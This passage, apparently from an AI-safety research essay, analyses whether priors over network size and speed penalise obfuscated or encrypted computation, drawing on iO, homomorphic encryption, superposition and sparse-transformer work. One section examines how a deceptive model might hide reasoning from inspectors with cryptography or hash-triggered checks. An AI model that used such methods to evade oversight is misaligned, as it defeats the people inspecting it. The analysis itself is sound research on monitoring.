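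Programs with loops allow much smaller results. Koppula, Lewko and Waters (2014), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation for Turing Machines with Unbounded Memory*, gave a construction whose overhead is polynomial in the security parameter, the length of the program and the length of its input, but does not grow with the memory that the program uses. Ananth, Jain and Sahai (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation for Turing Machines*, then brought the growth in program size down to a constant factor of two. Earlier schemes had multiplied the size by at least the security parameter. For a program M with inputs of at most L bits, the obfuscated size is

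2|M| + poly(λ, L)

where |M| is the length of M and the second term is a polynomial that does not depend on |M|. For a long enough program the second term becomes negligible, although it may be huge for programs of ordinary length. The proof assumes that a sufficiently secure iO scheme for circuits already exists, along with a suitable form of encryption. A similar result for circuits, which Muraleedharan and colleagues also describe, has a second term that grows with the depth of the circuit as well.

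The factor of two applies to storage, but running the obfuscated program still involves cryptographic work that the plain program does not need. A looped network could do this work by reusing its weights, but a short obfuscated program is little help in a network with separate weights for each layer.

*On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, examines how small an obfuscated program can be. In general it cannot be shorter than the original, and getting below twice the original size for all programs remains an open problem. The paper gets below twice the original size for a large class of useful programs by splitting each program into a secret part and a public part, and making the obfuscated code grow only with the secret part. It also shows how to replace padding with a public random string.

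Their approach matters for networks because most of a model's computation might not need hiding. If a program had a million bits of ordinary code and a 1,000-bit secret, the amount of obfuscated code would depend on the size of the secret. The basic version of their guarantee covers only pairs of programs that can be proved equivalent in a particular formal system. Covering all equivalent pairs requires further cryptographic tools that nobody has yet built from standard assumptions.

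Proofs of equivalence can also help reduce running time. Ordinary security proofs for iO lose strength exponentially as inputs get longer, because they effectively involve checking that two programs agree on every input. Compensating for this loss takes a larger security parameter, which makes the obfuscated program larger and slower. Shi, Ma and Dai, in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, avoid the loss for programs with short proofs of equivalence. The obfuscated program's size and running time are then quasilinear, meaning proportional to the size of the circuit and the proof, up to logarithmic factors. The factor that depends on the security parameter can still be very large.

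#### Implementations in 2025 and 2026

Working implementations of obfuscation still handle only tiny circuits. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports on Machina iO, a research team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE programme. Obfuscating a circuit with four input bits can take the team over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A four-bit function has only 16 possible inputs, so if it returns one bit, its table of answers is 16 bits long, and the file is 25 billion times larger. At this size, obfuscation also can't hide what the function computes, because anyone with the file can try all 16 inputs.

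PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a third-quarter target for obfuscating functions with at least 64 input bits, which it describes as the first practical iO beyond the scale of lookup tables. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin conceded in June 2026 that a secure and usable version remained out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

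In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) greatly reduced one of the main sources of overhead in running an obfuscated program. They estimate that this step is now at least 2^118 times faster and takes less than 10^(−31) percent of the total running time. The rest is still so slow that if the improved step took one nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10^24 seconds, over a million times the age of the universe.

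Muraleedharan and colleagues implemented their quantum circuit for generating a signature key without obfuscation, because even a quasilinear overhead would have been too large. The unobfuscated circuit already has between 226,000 and 699 million gates, depending on the security setting. They are more hopeful about hiding just the small secret key inside the scheme.

All of these figures describe known methods. No theorem shows that a secure obfuscated program has to be much larger or slower than the plain one, and the smallest circuit for a function has no overhead in gates. Some methods have less overhead but no security proofs, which makes them risky. Muraleedharan and colleagues mention one that hides quantum circuits among dummy gates and gates that cancel out, and researchers have attacked it with machine learning. PSE's *Is Boolean Obfuscation Easy* raises the possibility of obfuscating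 a Boolean circuit into another of similar or smaller size, which would achieve iO and perhaps more. The post suggests testing any candidate method by obfuscating a circuit that recognises one particular 128-bit string and measuring how long an attacker takes to find the string.

### The price of hiding a million gates

Suppose a plain program has a million gates, and its obfuscated version is 1,000 times larger and slower, which is less overhead than current implementations have. Listing the plain circuit takes about 42 million bits, because each gate needs 20 bits to identify each of its two inputs and 2 bits for its type. The obfuscated circuit has a billion gates, and identifying each input takes 30 bits, so the list is about 62 billion bits long, or nearly 8 gigabytes.

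Suppose also that the obfuscator is a program of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and uses a random seed of 256 bits. The measures then differ enormously in what they charge:

| What the prior charges for | Plain | Obfuscated | Added penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 1 million | 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| Running time, in proportion | 1 million | 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| Logarithm of running time | 20 | 30 | 10 |
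| Shortest description of the code (K) | at most 42 million | at most 42.8 million | at most about 800,000 |
| Code as stored | 42 million | 62 billion | about 62 billion |

Penalizing the number of gates makes the obfuscated version about 2^(1,000,000,000) times less likely than the plain one, while penalizing the logarithm of running time makes it only about 1,000 times less likely. Levin's Kt and Schmidhuber's Speed Prior both penalize the logarithm of running time, with a separate penalty for program length.

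The fourth row follows from a short argument. One way to describe the obfuscated code is to give the plain program, the obfuscator and the seed, with an instruction to run the obfuscator. Therefore

K(obfuscated code) ≤ K(plain code) + length of obfuscator + length of seed + a small constant

A real obfuscator may use billions of random bits, but it can generate them from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient attacker can tell from true randomness. Levin's Kt would also count the logarithm of the time taken to produce the code, but six hours at a billion steps per second adds only about 44 bits.

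So obfuscation barely increases K, however large the obfuscated program becomes. For a plain program of a few billion bits, the 800,000 bits for the obfuscator would be negligible. The last row shows a large increase for the same code, because it counts the bits a machine must store if it has only the obfuscated version.

### Functions and implementations

These penalties apply only to a prior over implementations. A prior over functions cannot favour the plain program, because the plain and obfuscated programs compute the same function f. They therefore have the same K(f), the same smallest circuit size C(f), the same minimum weight norm and the same probability P(f) under random weights. For example, if the plain circuit has a million gates, C(f) is at most a million even when a network uses the billion-gate version.

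Wyeth and Sturtivant's circuit prior can serve this purpose because it gives each circuit its own weight, 2^(−(g+1)) divided by the number of circuits with g gates. There are at most about 2^(42 million) circuits with a million gates, so the plain circuit has a weight of at least about 2^(−43 million). All circuits with a billion gates or more have a combined weight of 2^(−1 billion). The prior therefore favours the plain circuit over all its obfuscated versions combined by more than 950 million bits, however many seeds the obfuscator could have used.

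The number of seeds matters more if the prior comes from random bits or random weights. Suppose each obfuscated version takes S bits to store and the obfuscator makes R random choices, each leading to a different version. When coin flips supply the code, the probability of getting any one of the versions is

2^R · 2^(−S) = 2^(−(S − R))

The penalty is then S − R bits instead of S. In some lattice-based encryption schemes, random numbers make up most of each encrypted message, so R could be a large share of S. A preference for solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space might therefore penalize obfuscation much less than the size of the obfuscated code suggests. The difference would depend on the scheme and on how the network represents the code.

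#### The short description contains the plain program

The small K of obfuscated code does little to help a network that must hide how it works. The short description includes the plain program, so someone who found the description in the weights could read the program. A network that held only the obfuscated code would have to store it at full length.

If each gate takes about five weights to build, the billion-gate version would use about 5 billion weights, half the weights in a 10-billion-weight network. The plain version would use 5 million, or 0.05%. In an ordinary network, obfuscating even a moderately large program this way would take up capacity that the network could otherwise use to predict its training data.

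A looped network could hold an obfuscated program in much less space. By the result of Ananth and colleagues, obfuscating a program of one million bits produces one of two million bits plus the fixed term. By Musat's asymptotic formula, storing an incompressible string takes about 50,000 non-zero weights for one million bits and about 96,000 for two million. If the fixed term were small, the obfuscated program would therefore need only about twice as many weights, even if it ran 1,000 times more slowly. The 50-gigabyte file for a four-bit circuit suggests that in practice fixed overhead would account for most of the size.

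The smallest weights in Musat's theorem may also be hard to read, but that comes from compression, which doesn't increase the weight norm. An obfuscated program does increase it, by at least the weights needed to store its extra bits.

These proofs do not establish whether gradient descent could find an obfuscated program, or shrink one already in the weights. People can also build obfuscated networks deliberately, and the biases of training do not protect later users of those networks.

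### Functions that are hard to analyse from the start

Some functions resist analysis even in their plainest known form. The designs of standard ciphers and hash functions are public, but nobody knows how to recover a cipher's key from its output, or find an input that gives a chosen hash, much faster than by trying the possibilities one by one. No obfuscator has disguised a simpler version of these functions, so a prior can penalize them only for the resources needed to compute them.

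The design of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, makes its gate count easy to work out. The cipher scrambles sixteen 32-bit numbers by repeating a small step 80 times. Each step has four additions, four exclusive-ors and four rotations, and 16 more additions follow at the end. An addition of two 32-bit numbers takes at most 160 gates and an exclusive-or takes 32, while a rotation only rearranges wires. The total is

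336 × 160 + 320 × 32 = 64,000 gates

for each block of 64 bytes. The standard hash function SHA-256 uses 600 additions per block, or 96,000 gates, and about 29,000 gates for its other operations.

| Function | Compact program, roughly | Operations on 32-bit numbers | Log₂ of operations | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 | 500 bytes | about 1,000 | 10 | 64,000 |
| SHA-256 | 1,000 bytes | about 2,200 | 11 | 125,000 |

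At five weights per gate, ChaCha20 would take about 320,000 weights and SHA-256 about 625,000. In a network with 10 billion weights, these are 0.003% and 0.006% of the total. A looped network would need fewer weights for ChaCha20, because the cipher repeats the same step and its program is only about 4,000 bits long.

Depth is a tighter limit than size. ChaCha20 can run four of its steps at once, but 80 additions must still happen one after another. If a layer can do about one such addition, the 64-layer model that Hu and colleagues studied could not encrypt a block while producing a single token. It would have to write intermediate results into its text, where a reader could see them. A cipher with fewer rounds would fit more easily, and the 128-bit version of AES, another standard cipher, has ten.

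A circuit-size prior still makes a solution with the cipher 2^64,000 times less likely than the same solution without it. Training data can outweigh this penalty if the function is useful. Over a trillion tokens, saving 0.000000064 bits per token is enough to offset 64,000 bits. If a task required computing a hash, a preference for small circuits would not prevent the network from learning to do so, provided gradient descent could find the solution.

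Adding obfuscation leaves every answer unchanged, so it cannot make up for its overhead by improving predictions. All of that overhead counts against it unless something in training rewards concealment. Priors over implementations are therefore much better evidence against needless obfuscation than against functions that happen to be hard to analyse.

### Could a speed penalty rule out encrypted computation?

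An appendix to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers whether a deceptive model could use cryptography to hide its reasoning from people inspecting its internal states. It reviews the methods known at the time and concludes that they make computation more than 100 times slower, so even a moderately effective speed prior would probably select against them. It adds that the methods are also far from simple, so a prior that mixes speed and simplicity would penalize them for both slowness and complexity.

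The main candidate is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The post mentions an encrypted version of a small image classifier that took about 1.8 seconds to process one handwritten digit. Without encryption, a network of that size should need well under a millisecond. Garbled circuits, which encrypt the value on every wire, are faster, at an average of 23.2 processor cycles per gate in one implementation. The post excludes secret sharing and secure multi-party computation as relevant only when several agents work together.

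Encrypted computation also always takes as long as its worst case. It can't stop early on easy inputs, as an ordinary program can, because that would reveal something about the encrypted data. Penalizing an encrypted program's average running time would therefore have the same effect as penalizing its maximum running time.

The conclusion depends on how the penalty treats time. With a logarithmic penalty, a slowdown of 100 times adds fewer than seven bits, which would rule out very little. With a proportional penalty, what matters is how much of the computation the model encrypts. If it encrypts a share s of its computation and this part becomes F times slower, the total cost is multiplied by

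1 + s(F − 1)

With F = 100, encrypting a tenth of the computation makes the whole model about 11 times slower, while encrypting a thousandth makes it only about 10% slower. A penalty on running time could therefore prevent large-scale encrypted reasoning and still leave room for a small encrypted component, especially if that component helped the model obtain more reward.

Ordinary networks have no adjustable running time to penalize, but their fixed size has a similar effect. An encrypted component with a hundredfold overhead that fills a tenth of the network can compute only as much as an unencrypted component that fills a thousandth.

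The post's figures also understate the overhead for a network. The garbled-circuit implementation is fast because many processors have dedicated hardware for its cipher, whereas a network would have to build the cipher from its own units. With a cipher the size of ChaCha20, protecting one gate could take 64,000 additional gates, so the overhead would be closer to five orders of magnitude than to two.

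A more basic problem is that a model can't act on the result of a homomorphic computation without decrypting it, so the key has to be somewhere in the weights or activations. An inspector who can read all of them can find the key and decrypt everything else. Encryption alone would work only if the model passed the encrypted result to someone outside who held the key. Garbled circuits do not solve the problem either, since each one is secure for only one input and a model has to handle many.

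To use its own hidden results repeatedly, a model would need to hide the key inside a program that it can run but an inspector cannot understand. This requires obfuscation, and the overhead of iO is far higher than that of homomorphic encryption. The post's verdict on 2022 methods is therefore sound for any large hidden computation in a network with separate weights, and it still holds for 2026 implementations. It is less certain for looped models, where only an explicit penalty would discourage the extra computation time.

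The post also suggests limiting a model's access to randomness, which most encrypted computation requires. This limit would not affect an obfuscated program already in the weights, because obfuscation uses randomness to create the program, not to run it.

The proposal's weakest step is its claim that hiding computations "in plain sight" without cryptography appears to be impossible. The post concludes from this that good enough inspection tools should in principle detect deceptive features, such as a hard-coded check for unfamiliar inputs. But detecting a check is easier than working out which inputs trigger it, and a standard hash function can make the second task infeasible in practice with a circuit of 125,000 gates, all of them visible. A speed penalty aimed at the overhead of encryption would not work against such a circuit, because it has no overhead to remove.

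## Why a small circuit can still be hard to read

A prior on circuit size penalizes the extra gates that obfuscation adds, but it also penalizes extra gates that could make a network legible, meaning that a person could work out from the weights how the network reaches its answers. Programmers often add instructions to make code clearer. They store intermediate results that the program could do without, and they keep separate routines for separate jobs even when those routines could share steps.

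### The smallest circuit as an obfuscator

Shrinking a circuit as far as possible is a form of obfuscation. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible for every circuit if the obfuscator has unlimited running time. Their obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function.

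The proof is that if C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, the search returns the same circuit for both, so no algorithm can tell the two outputs apart.

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) uses a version that returns the smallest equivalent circuit, or the alphabetically first if several tie. This version needs no padding, because equivalent circuits of every size lead to the same output. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits can be written as "(a or b) and not (a and b)", which takes four gates, or as "(a and not b) or (not a and b)", which takes five. The search turns both into the same four-gate circuit, so nobody can tell from the result which one it started with.

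The smallest circuit therefore carries no trace of how anyone designed it. Barak and colleagues use a related argument against software watermarks, hidden marks that identify a copy of a program. They prove that efficient iO would remove even a weak kind of watermark, so the two cannot both exist. A search for the smallest circuit likewise removes any mark that leaves the function unchanged, along with any structure a designer added only to help readers. If training always reached the smallest circuit, the result would depend only on the function the network had learned, not on how training arrived at it.

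### What the smallest circuit gives away

iO hides only the differences between equivalent circuits, so it does not make the smallest circuit infeasible to understand. In some cases the smallest circuit is much easier to read than the original. Suppose a circuit hashes a 128-bit input with SHA-256 and returns 1 if the hash equals a stored value, and exactly one input passes. The circuit has about 125,000 gates, and nobody knows a practical way to find that input from them. But the smallest circuit for the same function has at most 128 gates, 127 to combine the input bits and one NOT, and anyone can read the accepted input from it.

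The hash check from the previous section has overhead when it tests for a single trigger, because a direct comparison with the trigger is about 1,000 times smaller. A perfect circuit-size prior would favour the direct comparison, although finding that circuit requires finding the trigger. The overhead disappears if the check accepts many inputs, such as all those whose hash begins with 20 zeros. About one input in a million passes this check, or 2^108 strings in all, and nobody knows a much smaller circuit that recognises them.

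Goldwasser and Rothblum give a cleaner example with ordered binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and branches on each one until it ends at 0 or 1. For a given order, every function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm can find it from any other diagram for the function. Replacing each diagram with the smallest one is therefore iO, as it is with circuits. But if the diagram accepts only one string, that string is easy to read from the smallest version. Many functions with small circuits have only enormous diagrams, so this is not a general way to make circuits legible.

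#### Whether the result is best-possible

Goldwasser and Rothblum also introduced best-possible obfuscation, which would connect iO more directly with legibility. An obfuscator O is best-possible if, for every efficient learner L that studies an obfuscated circuit, there is an efficient simulator S such that

L(O(C₁)) ≈ S(C₂) whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function

Anything someone can learn from the obfuscated circuit, they could also learn from any equivalent circuit of the original size. If the smallest circuit had this property, it would be as hard to read as any circuit of that size that computes the same function.

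Efficient iO has this property because someone who has C₂ can obfuscate it and study the result. O(C₂) looks just like O(C₁), so they learn what they would have learned from O(C₁). Goldwasser and Rothblum stress that this argument fails if obfuscating C₂ takes too long. It therefore does not apply to the search for the smallest circuit, for which no efficient method is known.

The hash check shows that the property itself fails too. Someone with the smallest circuit can read the accepted string, but someone with the original circuit cannot find it unless the hash function is insecure. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, the smallest circuit can be found efficiently and is best-possible. But hash functions would then also be quick to invert, so little could stay hidden.

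Barak and colleagues prove that, if an efficient obfuscator exists, an efficient analyst can learn at least as much from a function's smallest circuit as from an obfuscated version of it. The analyst can add dummy gates to the smallest circuit and run the obfuscator on it, and the output will look the same as the output for any other equivalent circuit padded to the same size. Sometimes the smallest circuit reveals much more than the obfuscated version. For the functions in the 2001 impossibility proof, an analyst can reconstruct the original source code from any efficient program that computes the function, including the smallest. How readable the smallest circuit is therefore depends on the function.

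### Superoptimised machine code

Software engineers have some experience of reading programs found by searching for the smallest or fastest version. A superoptimiser searches for machine code that does the same thing as a given fragment but is shorter or faster. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) traces the idea to work by Massalin in 1987. His program tried combinations of instructions from shortest to longest and stopped at the first one that did the same thing as the original.

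Massalin's search for the shortest program is a practical version of the search for the smallest circuit, and in both, the number of candidates grows exponentially with size. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 6 million sequences of four but about 10^17 sequences of ten. Massalin therefore discarded unpromising candidates early and used a fast probabilistic test of whether two programs were equivalent.

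Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) replaced the exhaustive search with a random one in *Stochastic Superoptimization*. Their program, STOKE, makes random changes to loop-free code, guided by a score that combines correctness and performance. It does not guarantee the best result, but starting from unoptimised code, it matched or beat the output of the compiler gcc at its highest optimisation setting, and in some cases it beat experts' handwritten assembly code.

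An old programmers' trick gives a sense of how compact code can look. The following expression averages two whole numbers x and y, rounding down:

(x AND y) + ((x XOR y) shifted right by one place)

With x = 6 and y = 3, or 0110 and 0011 in binary, AND gives 0010, which is 2. XOR gives 0101, which is 5, and shifting it right gives 2. Adding the two results gives 4, the average of 6 and 3 rounded down. This works because AND keeps the 1s that both numbers share, which count in full toward the average, while XOR keeps the 1s that only one number has, which count for half. Unlike adding and then halving, it never produces a sum too large for the machine to store. Few readers would guess the code's purpose from the operations alone.

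A search also finds a result without showing why it works. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) notes that superoptimisers are good at discovering particular rewrites but generally handle fixed fragments with fixed constants. Someone still has to work out the general rule behind a rewrite and when it holds.

However, the examples are short. A patient reader can work out what a few instructions do by trying inputs, and nothing about superoptimised code makes this infeasible in the cryptographic sense. But each fragment needs its own explanation, so a network with millions of them could be unreadable in practice even if each were easy to explain.

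### Superposition

A neural network can also become hard to read by packing several features into the same neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks. Researchers call the packing superposition when a network stores more features than it has neurons. In the notation of *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the activations of d neurons are approximately

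a(x) ≈ Φb

where b is a list of F zeros and ones that records which features are present, with F much larger than d. Each column of Φ gives the pattern of activity that stands for one feature. Most entries of b are zero for any one input, so few patterns overlap at a time.

#### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how a limit on neurons can produce superposition. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, and each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two neurons that can take negative values are enough if the network uses three directions 120 degrees apart:

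- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, the network adds their directions. To check for a feature, it takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and tests whether the result exceeds 0.25. With only A present, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the test is correct for all three. With A and B present, the results are 0.5 for A and B and −1 for C, so the test is still correct. It fails only when all three features are present, which happens for one input in a million. The directions then cancel, and the network misses all three features.

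The alternative is to give each feature its own neuron:

| | Two shared neurons | Three separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 3 |
| Non-zero connections, in and out | 10 | 6 |
| Sum of squared weights | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of weight sizes | about 7.5 | 6 |
| Inputs with an error | 1 in a million | none |

If each error adds 1 to the loss, the third neuron lowers the average loss by only 0.000001. Any larger penalty per neuron makes the shared version better. But its neurons are harder to interpret, because the first one is positive for A and negative for either B or C.

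A penalty on connections instead favors the separate version, which has four fewer connections and makes no errors. Weight decay favors neither version in this example, because their squared weights have the same sum. The frequency of the features also matters. If each were present in half the inputs, all three would occur together in one input out of eight, and sharing neurons would be much less attractive.

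#### Computing with shared neurons

In the example, the neurons only store features, but networks can also compute with features that share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer network that approximates the AND of every pair of m features using about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, while a design with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons. The paper also shows that deep networks with d neurons per layer can emulate sparse circuits about d^1.5 gates wide, using extra layers to correct the errors that build up.

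Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on how far superposition can shrink a network. For a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. For a million features, leaving out constant factors, these bounds are about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters. Merely storing a million features could take on the order of 20 neurons.

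The two results are compatible, even though 4,500 neurons for a million features is far more than 100 for half a million. The lower bound depends on how many bits it takes to specify what the network computes, and it takes many bits to list a million arbitrary pairs but hardly any to specify "every pair".

Adler and Shavit's bounds show that sharing neurons reduces the number of parameters less than it reduces the number of neurons. To compute a million ANDs of arbitrary pairs with a separate neuron for each, a network needs a million neurons but only about three million non-zero connections, two into each neuron and one out. If the ANDs share neurons, the network needs only thousands of neurons, but the number of parameters has to grow faster than the number of ANDs. Pressure to use few neurons, rather than few connections, therefore favours superposition.

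*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* relates the constructions to each other. Hänni and colleagues read features out with approximately linear maps, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage. The threshold removes small errors before they accumulate and allows close to d² features for d neurons. The paper also cites an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2025), in which reducing interference between features improved performance with the same number of parameters. Interference from superposition therefore hurts performance, and this could influence training even when the number of neurons is fixed.

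These results are mostly about what networks can do. Superposition is a leading but unconfirmed hypothesis for why trained language models are hard to read. Even where it occurs, it is weaker than cryptographic obfuscation, because anyone who knows the three directions in the example can recover the features with a few multiplications. Finding the directions is the hard part, and researchers have made progress by training a second network to express the activations with few active features at a time.

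### Transformers with few connections

If a penalty on connections discourages superposition, a network trained to have few connections should be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small transformers on Python code and forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero.

After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually lowered the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was non-zero at each point.

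The test of legibility used 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss below a target. It replaced each removed part's activation with that activation's average over the training data. The remaining circuit's size was the number of non-zero weights connecting its parts.

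At the same training loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Part of this difference comes from measuring size by counting connections. Nearly every weight in a dense model is non-zero, so ten units that take input from ten others have 100 connections, whether or not all of them matter. Treating small circuits as legible also assumes that size and legibility are linked, which is the point in question. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for legibility.

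Their manual study is better evidence. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the model uses two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list would dilute the average until the model used only one. Both predictions were correct, and the long lists also misled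 dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence that a circuit is understood than a low count of connections.

#### The cost in capability

For a fixed total number of weights, making the models sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this gap is due to current methods, but chips also multiply dense blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones, so Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also struggled to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

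To partly get around this problem, the researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one and learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and mapped the change onto the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type of quote mark. A second test, on the end of a line of code, showed a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

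*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. This follow-up tested a sparse model of Python code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. In the sparse models, but not the dense ones, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed two complementary checks. Examining single weights addresses a weakness of the circuit measurements, since one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

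#### Few connections or few neurons

Gao and colleagues also made models wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. The wider models predicted better and had smaller task circuits. Each neuron in a wider model has fewer connections on average, and there is less need for one neuron to serve several purposes. As in the three-feature example, more neurons can make a network easier to read.

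A prior would discourage these wider models if it penalized neurons, but not if it penalized only connections. A description-length prior would discourage them to a lesser degree, because recording which weights are non-zero takes more bits when there are more possible positions. Unless the positions follow a pattern, recording those of 10 million non-zero weights takes about 81 million bits in a network with a billion weights in total, and about 114 million bits in one with 10 billion.

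Gao and colleagues also tested circuits in which every part was restricted to two possible values, which makes a circuit easier to describe. Wider models with the same number of connections tended to do better on this test too. But models with more connections also did better, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Making a circuit smaller in one way may therefore not make it easier to read in every way.

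Having few connections is not enough to make a circuit easy to read either. Musat's matrix for storing a program is mostly zeros, yet it would probably look like noise. Every gate in the SHA-256 circuit has at most two inputs, which is about as sparse as a circuit can be, but this does not make it easier to invert. Gao and colleagues studied tasks with simple solutions that people already know. They leave open the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a sparse network would have a very large circuit for a person to read.

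## Which solutions gradient descent can find

A prior ranks finished solutions, but gradient descent has to reach one through many small improvements. If the intermediate steps toward a solution don't lower the error, training may never reach it, even if it has the shortest program or the fewest gates. Modeling training as random sampling leaves out this problem, because a random sampler draws each set of weights independently.

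### Parity and the limits of averages

Theorists often study this problem with parity functions. Write each of n input bits as 1 or −1 and choose a set S of k bits. The parity of S is

χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S

The parity of a set S of input bits is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1, and 1 otherwise. A learner sees random inputs with their parities and has to work out which bits are in S.

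Like the seven-bit parities, these functions rank highly under every prior in this debate. They are also easy to learn with Gaussian elimination, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which bits belong to S. With 100 input bits, slightly more than 100 examples are enough.

Gradient descent has much more trouble learning a parity because it uses the examples only through averages. Two parities over different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. So if S has ten bits, a guess that includes nine of them is no more accurate than a coin flip, and its accuracy doesn't show which bits are right.

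In the statistical-query argument, each entry of the gradient is an average over the examples, and it depends on S only through the correlation between χ_S and some function g of the input. If g stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ. If noise or rounding hides correlations smaller than τ, one average can rule out at most 1/τ² candidate parities.

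With 100 input bits and τ = 0.01, each average rules out at most 10,000 sets:

| Bits in the parity | Bits needed to name the set | Gates | Possible sets | Averages needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 161,700 | 16 |
| 5 | 26 | 16 | 75 million | 7,500 |
| 10 | 44 | 36 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.7 billion |
| 20 | 69 | 76 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^16 |

A network with a million weights gets a million averages from each gradient, so it would need at least 1,700 steps to learn a ten-bit parity and about 54 billion to learn a 20-bit one. The 20-bit parity's description is only 25 bits longer, and its circuit has only 40 more gates. More precise gradients would help, but a typical correlation in the ten-bit case is about 2 × 10^(−7), and measuring an average precisely enough to detect it takes roughly 10^13 examples.

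The argument assumes that S could be any set of k bits. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) instead prove limits that depend on symmetry in the training method. A fully connected network with standard random starting weights treats all input bits alike, so the parity of the first ten bits is as hard to learn as the parity of any other ten. They also prove that some functions are hard to learn if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

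Parity may not be the only function that a short program can compute but gradient descent can't learn. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that networks with random starting weights can't learn to tell one connected random graph from two separate ones of half the size, when the graphs are sparse and have few short loops. A short program can do this by following the edges.

### Small parities in practice

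Networks do learn parities of a few bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network, some with only one neuron, on parities of k bits out of n, with k from two to four and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. They varied the starting weights, the loss function and the number of examples per step. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, as the statistical-query argument predicts, though the growth became steeper for larger inputs.

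The error usually stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell suddenly. The experiments count against explaining this drop as a lucky find after a blind search. A blind search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, and hardly on which examples the network saw.

For a unit that switches on when a weighted sum of the input bits is positive, the initial gradient for the weight on bit i depends on how strongly the unit's on-off state correlates with χ_S · xᵢ. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is in S, because xᵢ cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. When k is small, the unit usually correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the weights on the bits in S receive slightly larger gradients. This difference builds up over many steps during the plateau before it visibly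 affects the error.

These results also show that gradient descent can find some functions much sooner than their share of weight space suggests, as long as there is even a faint signal to follow. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note that the chance of a random network resembling a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. Drawing random weights would therefore take a number of attempts exponential in n, while gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps when k is fixed.

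### Efficient solutions that training misses

*Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (Nye and Saxe, 2018) reports an early direct test of whether training finds small circuits. Theorists had long used parity to argue for deep networks, because shallow circuits for it are much larger than deep ones. As far as Nye and Saxe knew, nobody had directly checked whether deep networks learn the smaller circuit.

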